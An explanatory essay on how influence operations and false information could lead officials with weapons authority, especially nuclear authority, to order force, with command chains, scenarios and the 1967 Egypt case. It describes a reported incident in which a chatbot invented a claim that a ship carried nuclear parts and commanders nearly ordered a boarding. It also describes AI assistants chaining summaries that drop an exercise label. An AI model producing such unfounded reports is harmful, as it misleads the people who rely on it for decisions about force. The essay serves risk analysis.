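# Influence operations against officials who control weapons: could they cause a catastrophe?

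## Who can order the use of weapons, and how information reaches them

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a person believes or decides by controlling, forging or selecting the information that reaches them. Governments have long run such operations against enemy commanders, rival cabinets and foreign publics. Some operations target people who hold weapons authority, which is the recognised power to order or carry out the use of a weapon. Both a head of state and the officer in charge of an air-defence battery hold it. An attacker who deceives or persuades one of these people does not need to steal a warhead or break into a launch computer, because the official gives a real order that subordinates have good reason to obey.

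Propaganda, hacking and honest error resemble influence operations against officials but are distinct from them. Propaganda aimed at the public works on people who cannot launch weapons, so it matters here only when it reaches an official, perhaps through pressure from voters or a rumour that an aide repeats. Hacking acts on machines, and an intruder who made a missile fire without any order could cause a disaster without influencing an official at all. But if an intruder plants a false track on a radar screen and a weapon is fired because an officer believes it, the case counts as an influence operation. Honest error involves no deceiver. A faulty chip or a training tape can convince a warning crew that missiles are coming, and both happened during the Cold War. These errors are still useful evidence because they show what officials do when their information is false.

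A catastrophe here means at least several hundred thousand deaths from one connected chain of events, though any threshold is a convention. A single large warhead over a big city could kill that many people, and a general nuclear exchange would kill far more. A nervous missile crew shooting down an airliner would not meet the threshold, but it could lead to a catastrophe if the other side retaliated and the fighting grew.

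### Who can order nuclear use

A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these demands the always/never dilemma. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares how nine nuclear-armed states handle this dilemma, and distinguishes the authority to order a strike from the ability to carry it out. A leader may hold the sole legal power to order a strike but have no means of firing a missile, while a launch crew has the means but no right to use them on its own. Most states therefore require two people to act together at each link in the chain of command. That rule guards against a rogue crew, but not against a leader who orders a strike because of a lie.

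In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and needs no one else's consent. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the National Security Council wrote this principle down in 1948 and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Military advisers may counsel the president, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) they must then transmit and implement the order. Officials have given conflicting accounts of the defense secretary's role. William Perry, a former secretary, maintained that the secretary has no authority to stop an order. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that the system's designers set out to remove obstacles to a launch, not to create a deliberative process.

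Russian military doctrine also gives the decision to the president, though in practice he may not act alone. Lewis and Tertrais report that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together. The president and the minister each reportedly keep a Cheget, a briefcase linked to a dedicated command network, and the chief probably has one too. It is unclear whether the minister or the chief could block a launch by withholding a code. Russia also has a last-resort system, Perimetr, which officers could use to send launch orders if the Kremlin or the General Staff had activated it, nuclear explosions on Russian soil were certain, and the officers had lost all contact with the leadership.

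Chinese nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces. Its chairman, Xi Jinping, was the only civilian among its seven members when the party chose a new commission in 2017. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the decision to use nuclear weapons would probably be his alone, perhaps after consulting the Politburo's Standing Committee. A later commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), states more firmly that the chairman alone has operational authority. As of 2019, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which delays a launch, but submarines on patrol cannot keep the two apart.

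In India, only the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use, but the armed forces' 2017 joint doctrine leaves the final decision to the prime minister alone. The national security adviser may have to authenticate that decision. In Pakistan, the formal power belongs to the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and service chiefs under the prime minister, though outside analysts usually assume that the army has the most influence there. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 reorganised the top of Pakistan's armed forces around the army chief, but its effect on nuclear decisions is unclear from public information.

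Deceiving one person could therefore be enough in the United States and India, and probably in China. In Russia, an operation might have to deceive two more people, and in Pakistan perhaps a committee or perhaps one general. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making Individual Versus Group Process*, writes more broadly that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to concentrate the authority to order nuclear use in a single head of state.

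### From a warning to a launch order

A leader who can decide alone still depends on other people for the facts. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, procedures and links that warn nuclear forces and carry orders to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the American version includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs minute by minute how it would work if Russia fired missiles at the United States. The timetable is an unofficial estimate by one expert, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and critic of the system.

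| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to warning teams |
| 4 | The warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial advisers into an emergency conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
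| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives a decision to the Pentagon's command centre and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The command centre formats and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, set the targets and unlock the missiles |
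| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US soil |

Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the conference call normally starts with duty officers, who try to confirm what is happening, then bring in more senior people, and add the president last. In a massive surprise attack, they would skip most of these steps. By the time the president joins, then, others have usually formed a view of the event, and the president hears that view rather than the sensor data. Some advisers may not join in time, and according to Blair, those who do only listen unless the president asks them to speak.

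The decision window is the time between a warning and the last moment at which a leader can order a response. Blair's timetable leaves the president about seven minutes to deliberate. Knight-Boyle cites an expert estimate of less than ten minutes from the first notification, while Lewis, writing alone for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allows two or three at best. A commentary in AI Frontiers gives 15 to 30 minutes, but that includes the time needed to verify the attack, and it predicts that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons will cut the total to single digits. These limits apply only if the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. The president may also wait, because part of the force does not depend on a quick decision. In Blair's timetable, the submarines do not begin firing until minute 35, after the first explosions.

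The main technical protection against a false warning is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm an attack. The United States uses infrared satellites, which detect heat, and ground radars, which bounce radio waves off objects in flight. A fault or trick that affects one should not affect the other. The radars are at five sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Their range of about 3,000 miles lets them detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch.

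That delay is a weakness because the president's first briefing comes at about the moment when the radars begin to detect anything. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure could order a launch before the radar data arrives. The rule also covers only whether missiles are in the air. No sensor can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on a missile built to carry either, and nobody can reliably predict the target of a glide vehicle that changes course. Heat sensors and radar also can't show why somebody fired.

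Once the emergency conference turns to nuclear options, officers convert it into a formal decision conference. The president may choose from a "black book" of prepared strikes, ask planners for a new one, or do nothing. To give an order, the president reads a code from a card, nicknamed the biscuit, which proves his or her identity. The command centre then sends a message of about 150 characters, and the launch crews compare its codes with those on sealed cards in their safes. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, even if the other six officers refuse. The missiles could launch within two minutes of the order, and nobody can recall them.

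*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that lists the official steps between message and weapon release: transmission, receipt, decoding, validation, authentication, verification and unlocking. Hayes notes that when the command calculates whether a weapon will reach its target, it assumes the order was properly issued. The authentication steps can establish only that the order came from the president, not that the president had the facts right. Crews in underground bunkers have almost no context for judging an order, so the last people able to object on the merits are the officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command.

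The officers would have more room to object if the president called unexpectedly with no missiles incoming, because there would be no deadline for a decision. Kehler said that he would have asked what was happening and why he and the president were discussing nuclear weapons at all. If an operation talked a president into a first strike in peacetime, the officers would therefore have many questions. In a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, however, they would already have what Kehler calls an "entering argument" for considering nuclear use, and a false report that fitted the crisis would seem less strange to them.

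All of this detail calls for some caution, because much of it comes from retired officers and outside experts, who disagree even on simple points. For example, Knight-Boyle says the "football", the briefcase that follows the president, contains communications equipment, whereas the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes war plans and no communications gear.

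### Other weapons and lower ranks

Nuclear weapons are an exception in requiring an order from a head of state. In air defence, a captain or a major often makes the decision, and the time available depends on how fast the target is moving and how far away it is detected. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so a battery that detects it 60 kilometres away has four minutes before it is overhead. A ship has about 100 seconds if a sea-skimming missile travelling at 300 metres a second appears over its radar horizon 30 kilometres away. To identify the target, the crew may have one radar, a transponder signal and an unanswered radio call. Rules of engagement can require a superior's approval or a second identification, but commanders tend to loosen these rules in wartime, when false information is also most common.

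Conventional missiles allow more time per target, but there are many more targets. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 360 a day. A president or defence secretary could not examine that many, so commanders and their targeting staffs must make most of the choices. A mistaken conventional strike can affect nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that attacks on nuclear weapons infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side did not expect the other to find its action so threatening.

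Offensive cyber units also work under delegated authority. In the United States, a 2018 presidential memorandum let the president delegate approval of certain operations to the defense secretary, mainly to speed them up. A unit that acted on a forged report about an enemy network might cause little physical harm, but the targeted state often cannot tell whether an intrusion is meant for spying or for disabling its warning systems, and it may assume the latter.

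The public knows least about chemical and biological stocks. International inspectors have verified the destruction of all the chemical arsenals that states have declared, so the stocks that remain are secret, as are the rules for using them. One known example comes from Iraq, which told United Nations inspectors in 1995 that during the 1991 Gulf War it had delegated in advance the authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. Under such an arrangement, a local commander who had lost contact with the capital and believed a false report of its destruction could have launched them without asking anybody.

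Lower-ranking officers often decide faster than presidents and with fewer people to contradict them, which makes them easier to deceive. But unless the deceived officer controls a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, mass death would also require someone else to misread the officer's action or choose to escalate in response.

### Four channels for false information

False information can reach any of these people through warning sensors, intelligence assessments, messages between governments, the open media, or a leader's advisers.

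Warning sensors are the hardest of these to corrupt, at least at the top. A deceiver has to produce a false physical signal or tamper with the data, and for missile warning has to do this for two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Older American NC3 had no connection to the internet, but Knight-Boyle expects modernisation to increase its exposure to cyberattack. Disabling a sensor may also help a deceiver, since officers who lose their satellites lose a way to disprove a false report.

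Intelligence assessments move more slowly, and analysts can compare an agent's report with intercepts and photographs. But the leader usually receives a summary rather than the raw material. The assessments also affect the warning process. Knight-Boyle writes that officers are more likely to alert the president if other intelligence supports the sensor data, especially during a crisis. Planted evidence that an enemy is preparing to strike might have no effect for weeks and then make an ambiguous radar return look like an attack.

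Governments communicate with each other through ambassadors, hotlines and telephone calls, some well protected and some improvised. In the months around the 2020 US election, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack. A forged call could convey the opposite message, and even just blocking a genuine call would leave the other side guessing about the caller's intentions.

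No one authenticates what a leader watches, reads or hears from friends. Synthetic media (images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI), including deepfakes that imitate real people or events, can reach a leader this way without touching a military network. AI Frontiers asserts that such material has already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated imagery and promoted it online. The commentary does not link any of this to a decision to use a weapon. An adviser who is deceived, bribed or simply wrong can also mislead a leader, because the adviser has the leader's trust and can speak after the formal briefing is over.

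### AI among the advisers

Some of that advice now comes from software. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, published an AI strategy on 9 January that aims for an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The secretary ordered seven projects. One, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

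Agent Network has since launched with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It builds on work by Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes Maven as a platform that analyses and fuses sensor data. The department says commanders make every targeting decision, but its announcement gives no figures on how often they accept the agents' options or how the agents handle planted data.

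The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February roundtable of more than 60 specialists. They observed that AI is already used in parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They distinguished eight uses, ranging from weapons research and maintenance through situation monitoring, planning and communications to decision-making and directing forces. They thought research was among the less risky uses and that decision support might be an extreme risk. One panellist argued that slowness is useful because the time diplomats and officers take to talk can calm a crisis.

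Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Joint Staff, described in a paper for that meeting how an AI adviser might be introduced in small steps. The black book could move from a binder to a tablet and then be linked to databases. The software might next offer information that the president seemed to want but had not known how to request, and later recommend courses of action. Long thought each step could be reasonable but would probably be riskier than the one before. He was less worried about early warning, where he judged the danger of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with that of the present semi-automated system. He also noted that machine learning already does much of the initial processing of the satellite images that US military targeting relies on.

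There is no public evidence that an AI adviser takes part in a president's launch conference. AI Frontiers argues that, apart from the legal limits on AI in nuclear command, leaders would never defer to one. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is a fair answer to the fear that machines will launch missiles by themselves, but a weaker one to the fear of deception, because a leader can reject all advice from AI and still rely on staff whose reports AI has sorted. Kimball raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and describes commanders under pressure choosing from options written by an algorithm. If those options appear within seconds, hardly anyone will have read the reports behind them, and a forged report would only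 have to get past the software.

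## Theory: how false information could lead to the use of weapons

A forged report that gets past the software and the staff to an official causes harm only if it changes what the official does. People who study nuclear crises have described several ways this could happen. Some take minutes and depend on one person believing one lie. Others take years, and sometimes the official does not have to believe the lie.

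### Five routes from a lie to an order

The quickest route is a false report that an attack has begun. A forged signal or message enters a warning channel, and the officers on duty cannot rule it out in the minutes they have, so they pass it up the chain of command. The leader expects to lose part of the force by waiting and orders retaliation for an attack that never happened. A real event can also be misread. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of an article in Foreign Affairs, gives the example of an American leader who mistakes a Russian missile test for a nuclear strike. Dual phenomenology, which uses two kinds of sensor, prevents many such errors, but some risk remains. Herbert Lin of Stanford University writes in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI cannot solve what he calls the "test tape"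 problem, because recognising a training tape takes knowledge from outside the command system. A good forgery would pose the same problem, and officers would need time to check with somebody outside the system.

A leader may also order a strike because of a false belief that the enemy is about to launch a missile. A deceiver can encourage this belief by planting signs of preparation, such as a forged order or an altered satellite image. Analysts match these with genuine troop movements, the leader concludes that war is coming anyway, and striking first begins to look like the lesser evil. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, trace this fear through Cold War strategy. They write that Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because of intelligence that the Kennedy administration had considered a pre-emptive strike plan the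 year before. A forged report could have led him to believe the same thing. A false belief can also become partly true. A government that expects an attack raises its alert level, the enemy notices and does the same, and analysts then find real preparations. Lin doubts that AI will make anyone more confident in judging an adversary's intent.

An operation can also shape a leader's view of an adversary slowly. Over months or years, it feeds the leader and the people around them a consistent picture of the adversary, perhaps as implacable, perhaps as weak and bluffing, until they hold that view as their own. In a crisis, they interpret an ambiguous act to fit that view and choose force, or push the adversary further than they would otherwise have dared. None of the reports they receive has to be false, because a selection of true ones can create the same picture, so a fact-checker may find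 nothing to expose. The most useful people to deceive also differ between countries. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr noted in 2020 that the Russian president allegedly took in little except what his intelligence agencies gave him, while the American president of the time seemed to have little interest in intelligence at all.

Public pressure can push a leader to act on news they privately doubt. A false story spreads, voters and legislators demand a response, and waiting for confirmation looks like weakness. This may happen even if nobody set out to deceive. Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University, traced how accounts that repackage news turned a routine headline about Chinese military aircraft near the island into "TAIWAN ON HIGH ALERT", which drew tens of thousands of likes and reposts. In 1962 President Kennedy had six days to deliberate before he told the public about the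 missiles in Cuba, and the White House persuaded two newspapers to hold the story. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr think a leader is unlikely to have that long to deliberate in private today. However, public pressure builds too slowly to affect a decision made in a few minutes, and an operation can also use it to push a government towards peace. It seems most dangerous in the days before a nuclear decision, when leaders are choosing whether to mobilise or to hit a conventional target.

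False information can also create distrust, which makes people disbelieve something true. In a crisis between two governments, one might send an honest reassurance. The other has seen so many forgeries and false denials that it discounts the message and takes precautions, which the sender interprets as preparations for war. The deceiver doesn't need to make anyone believe a particular falsehood. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr call the lack of trusted channels perhaps the greatest concern. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future* gives a small example from the 2026 war with Iran, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted live video of his hands to prove that he was alive. It uses the common term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain once people suspect even genuine evidence.

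### Jervis on misperception

Governments can misread each other even when nobody is deceiving them. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new information to what they already believe. He did not think this was simply foolish, because nobody can interpret an ambiguous event without some prior idea of what is likely. But it means an early mistake about an adversary tends to last, because each new event seems to confirm it.

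Jervis contrasted two explanations of how wars begin. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because it doubts the other side's resolve, so the remedy is to threaten it more credibly. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression, and threats make war more likely. A policy that prevents war with one kind of adversary can therefore cause war with the other. A deceiver could get even a rational leader to choose the harmful policy by misleading them about which kind of adversary they face. Jervis also held that people see an adversary's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. If a deceived air-defence officer shot down an aircraft, the government that lost it would probably assume that the other country's leaders had ordered the attack.

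Much of deterrence theory assumes that leaders understand their situation and act on it sensibly. Essays in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* argue that new technologies weaken this assumption by affecting the psychology of decision-makers in a crisis.

### Wars that a third party starts

A state has no reason to convince a nuclear-armed rival that it is under attack, since the rival would fire at the deceiver. A false report of attack makes more sense coming from someone who wants two other states to fight. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. During the Cold War, the usual scenario was that a smaller power would explode a warhead in a superpower's territory and leave it to blame the other superpower. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr describe a version without a warhead, in which a third party,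 with or without state backing, spreads false information during a conflict and so puts pressure on leaders to do what they otherwise would not.

A third party would still have to imitate one state well enough to convince the other, while both had good reason to ask who stood to gain. If either state traced the forgery, it might retaliate. A general nuclear war would probably harm the third party too, so few governments would want one, although some might want a limited war between their enemies and misjudge where it would stop. A group that welcomed mass death would not be deterred by these consequences, but it would be less likely than a government to have the access and the knowledge of military procedure that a convincing forgery requires. Language models reduce the skill needed to make the material but do much less to provide the access.

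Between the two adversaries, the more likely danger is that an operation with a limited aim causes inadvertent escalation. A government that does not want a war might spread false stories to frighten an opponent or divide its allies, and the opponent might interpret the stories as preparation for war.

### How far a single report can move a belief

Jervis's observation about prior beliefs has a counterpart in Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after seeing new evidence. To get the new odds of an event, the person multiplies their earlier odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the rule.

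Suppose an official reads one forged report of an attack and judges that such a report is 50 times more likely if an attack is happening than if it is not. On a quiet day, the official might start by putting the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000, or odds of 1 to 99,999. The report raises the odds to 50 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.05 per cent. In a crisis, the same official might start at 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. The same report then raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34 per cent.

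| Situation | Belief before | After one report | After two reports wrongly thought independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.001% | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| Crisis | 1% | 34% | 96% |

The forgery is the same in both rows, and the official makes no logical error in either. The crisis had already brought the official most of the way to believing what the deceiver wants.

In the last column, the official mistakes a repeated report for separate confirmation. A second report that merely repeats the first adds no evidence, so the belief in a crisis should stay at 34 per cent. The official instead multiplies the odds by 50 again and arrives at 96 per cent. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes how AI tools could produce this mistake without anyone intending to deceive. One assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, another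 turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label marking the strike as an exercise is lost along the way, and an officer receives three consistent documents about one invented event.

The figure of 50 also depends on how common the official thinks forgeries are. It is 50 if the report would appear half the time when an attack is real, and once in a hundred similar situations when it is not. If forgers became so active that the report appeared in one in four situations without an attack, the right figure would be 2, and the crisis belief would rise only from 1 to about 2 per cent. Officials who know about forgery are therefore much harder to fool. But they would have to discount a genuine report in the same way, so distrust can also lead them to disbelieve a true reassurance or a true warning.

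### Why most attempts would fail

A belief of 34 per cent, or even 96 per cent, is only one step towards the use of a weapon. A weapon is used only if the false information reaches the official, the official believes it, nobody corrects it in time, the official prefers force to every other response, and subordinates carry out the order. The chance that all five steps happen is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. The figures here are also invented.

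| Step | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The information reaches the official | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The official believes it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The official prefers force | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Subordinates carry out the order | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All five | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.012, or 1.2% |

In ordinary times, none of the probabilities in the table is tiny, but the attempt fails 9,999 times in 10,000 because a defender can stop it at any of five steps. A crisis weakens several of these defenses at once. Staff hurry reports upward, the official already half expects an attack, there is less time to check, force is under discussion, and officers are less surprised to receive an order. No probability in the table rises more than fourfold, but the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, which is their product, rises 120-fold.

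A deceiver could try more than once. If ten independent attempts each had a 1.2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 11 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent. Officials who caught one forgery would look harder at the next, though forgeries that went unnoticed might make later ones more believable. The five steps end with the use of a weapon, so for a missile-battery commander the calculation needs at least one more factor, the chance that the fighting then grows into a catastrophe.

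An incident in 2026 followed much of this chain, although nobody intended to deceive anyone. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which relays a CNN report based on four anonymous sources, an American intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced the false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the claim as an ordinary report, and commanders believed it. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation. By then, only a correction could prevent the use of force. However, the planned operation was a boarding, which officers will order far more readily than a nuclear strike. CNN's sources said that comparable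 errors had happened before.

### Scenarios for Taiwan, Korea and Europe

Several researchers have combined such steps into scenarios set in particular places. In March 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published three by Lin, about Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. In his article, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, he counts provocative content, distractions and misleading truths as bad information, along with lies. He argues that language models let more people produce all of it, in enormous volumes and with less expertise. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, writes that AI in the three scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear states use to show their intentions.

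The setting in which a forgery appears matters as much as the technology used to make it. During a military exercise, real troops are already moving, so a forger only has to invent a false purpose for them. According to Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr, many analysts think that Russia and North Korea might use a few nuclear weapons to halt a conventional war they were losing, and a false report of imminent defeat could lead them to do so sooner. Lin also argues that fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them. In an excerpt that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted as *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment...* (2026), he writes that analysts must treat every plausible false lead as potentially meaningful. This leaves them less time to correct the one forgery that matters.

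The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, had studied the subject five years earlier with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. CSIS's *Influence and Escalation* (2021) presents eight scenarios, four about Russia and four about China, in which influence operations hinder American crisis management and strain alliances while nuclear weapons are in the background. It starts from the premise that both countries expect to be weaker in a conventional war with the United States and use covert or deniable information operations to get their way while limiting the risk of escalation. The danger in these scenarios is therefore that a government trying to avoid nuclear war may misjudge how much an operation will provoke its opponent.

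In a chapter of Three Tweets to Midnight, a 2020 Hoover Institution book about nuclear crises in the age of social media, Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr argue that more information does not bring better interpretation. Officials now have better satellite images than Kennedy had, and a secret deployment like the one in Cuba would be harder to hide. But they also have more unreliable material to sort and less time before the public knows, and domestic politics may have influenced the intelligence analysis they receive. Leaders can threaten each other directly, without going through experts, as the American president did in his 2017 tweets at Kim Jong Un. One of their examples is a report of a nuclear explosion in contested territory, which could affect leaders and the public at once, before anyone had verified it.

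### Would a leader act on it?

Many people doubt these stories, with good reason. Leaders receive unverified reports constantly and learn to discount them, and nearly all of them dread nuclear war. Jervis himself thought most statesmen know that nobody can be sure where violence will end once it starts. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both reacted aggressively at first and then grew more cautious, although each had advisers or partners who wanted him to be tougher. When American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear weapon, one officer's persistent opposition prevented its use. A fake video also does no physical damage itself, and physical damage, casualties and the choice of target drive escalation, whatever part AI plays, according to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews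 and an expert workshop.

But the caution of 1962 took days to develop. The first reactions were aggressive, and a leader with seven minutes might never get past them. Fear of nuclear war restrains a leader who thinks war is avoidable, but a leader convinced that the enemy will strike within the hour may fear waiting more than firing. A fake video can also lead an officer to do real damage. If a deceived commander sinks a ship, the other government will be responding to real deaths, which its own intelligence will confirm. The Atlantic Council study also finds that the speed and opacity of military AI leave more room for misperception. The objection is convincing for a lone deepfake outside a crisis, but much weaker for a false report that arrives during one and agrees with what the leader already fears.

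Drollette responds to doubters by citing an episode from October 2022, when Russia spread false claims that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive mixed with radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, whose analysis he describes, argues that Russia wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies and to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. This is good evidence that a government will lie about nuclear threats to gain an advantage in a war, but weaker evidence for Lin's scenarios, because nobody used a nuclear weapon as a result.

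### What scenarios leave open

A scenario can show that a chain of events is possible and help officials notice where it might fail. It cannot show how likely the chain is, because the writer decides that every step will succeed. A story with named ships and a plausible sequence of messages feels more convincing than a bare outline, but each additional event it requires makes it less likely.

Expert forecasts provide a rough check on these estimates. Experts surveyed by the Open Nuclear Network (2026) and the Swift Centre put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 per cent. They raised it to 3.4 per cent if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region and lowered it to 1.1 per cent if it did not. Suppose that there is a one-in-five chance of a serious crisis in that time (again an invented figure) and that an exchange could happen only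 in such a crisis. The risk within the crisis would then be 6.5 per cent. Five or six forgeries at 1.2 per cent each would account for nearly all of that, even though the forecast covers every cause, from deliberate attack to accident. Either the crisis column in the table is too pessimistic, or deceivers would make very few serious attempts, or the experts are too optimistic. The forecasts are judgements, not measurements, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

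CSIS says only that existing assumptions about how far influence operations can escalate "may not prove sound". Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr ask for more research on how the information environment changes what leaders and the public want before and during a crisis, and on whether its effects differ between political systems.

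## Past decisions made on false information

Unlike forecasts and scenarios, past cases have known outcomes. Long before synthetic media, officials with authority over weapons acted on false information, and historians can now trace what many of them heard and what they did next. Somebody probably lied in some of these cases, while in others a computer, a misaligned radar or a badly timed exercise misled people unintentionally. The difference matters because only someone who is lying can choose the story and its timing to suit a particular official.

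### The Soviet report to Egypt in 1967

In early 1967 guerrillas were raiding Israel from Syria and Jordan, and Israel was threatening to strike back. Syria had a defence pact with Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, depended on Soviet weapons. On 13 May Soviet officials told the Egyptians that Israel had massed about 11 brigades to attack Syria. There was no such build-up. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* identifies at least three channels for the report. Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, heard it during a stop in Moscow, and Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry each received it in Cairo. All three channels led back to the Soviet government, so they did not independently confirm the report, though to Nasser they could easily have seemed to.

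Egypt began moving troops into Sinai the next day. In his battle order, Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, who ran the armed forces, cited "reliable reports" of huge Israeli troop concentrations (Amer (1967), in *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai*). The Egyptian chief of staff, General Muhammad Fawzi, flew to Syria on 14 May to check. He returned on the 15th and told Amer that there was no sign of the Israeli brigades and that the Syrians were not as alert as a country facing invasion would be. Fawzi wrote in his memoirs that Amer showed no reaction. Richard Parker, an American diplomat in Cairo at the time, retells the episode in a study of the war's conspiracy theories (Parker (1992), in *The June War*). Israel and the United States also denied the report. By 20 May, the UN secretary-general had told the Security Council that his observers saw no troop concentrations on either side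 of the border (*Withdrawal of the UNEF from the United Arab Republic* (1967), reprinted by Jewish Virtual Library).

Egypt's own general had therefore disproved the report within two days, before Egypt had done anything irreversible. Egypt still demanded that UN peacekeepers leave Sinai, then closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, knowing that Israel would treat the closure as a cause for war. Israel attacked on 5 June.

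Parker points out that on 15 or 16 May Nasser could have claimed that his troops had scared Israel off. He did not, which suggests that he or Amer wanted the confrontation. Fawzi says both men told him before 1967 that they would use any chance to get rid of the UN force. Nasser himself gave two versions. On 22 May he told air force officers that he had had no plan before the 13th (Nasser (1967), in *Egypt Reimposes a Blockade on the Straits of Tiran*). On 26 May he told trade unionists that he had already had authority to carry out a plan at the right time, which came when Israel threatened Syria (Nasser, in *Statement by President Nasser to Arab Trade Unionists*). He added that Egyptian reconnaissance had found all the Israeli brigades facing Syria, which contradicts both Fawzi and the UN observers. Other Arab governments had been mocking Egypt for its passivity. Nasser and Amer also badly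 overrated their army, which Parker considers the most important mistake. The false report gave Nasser an occasion to act and a public justification. It probably explains why the crisis came in May, but it explains much less about why he let it grow into a war.

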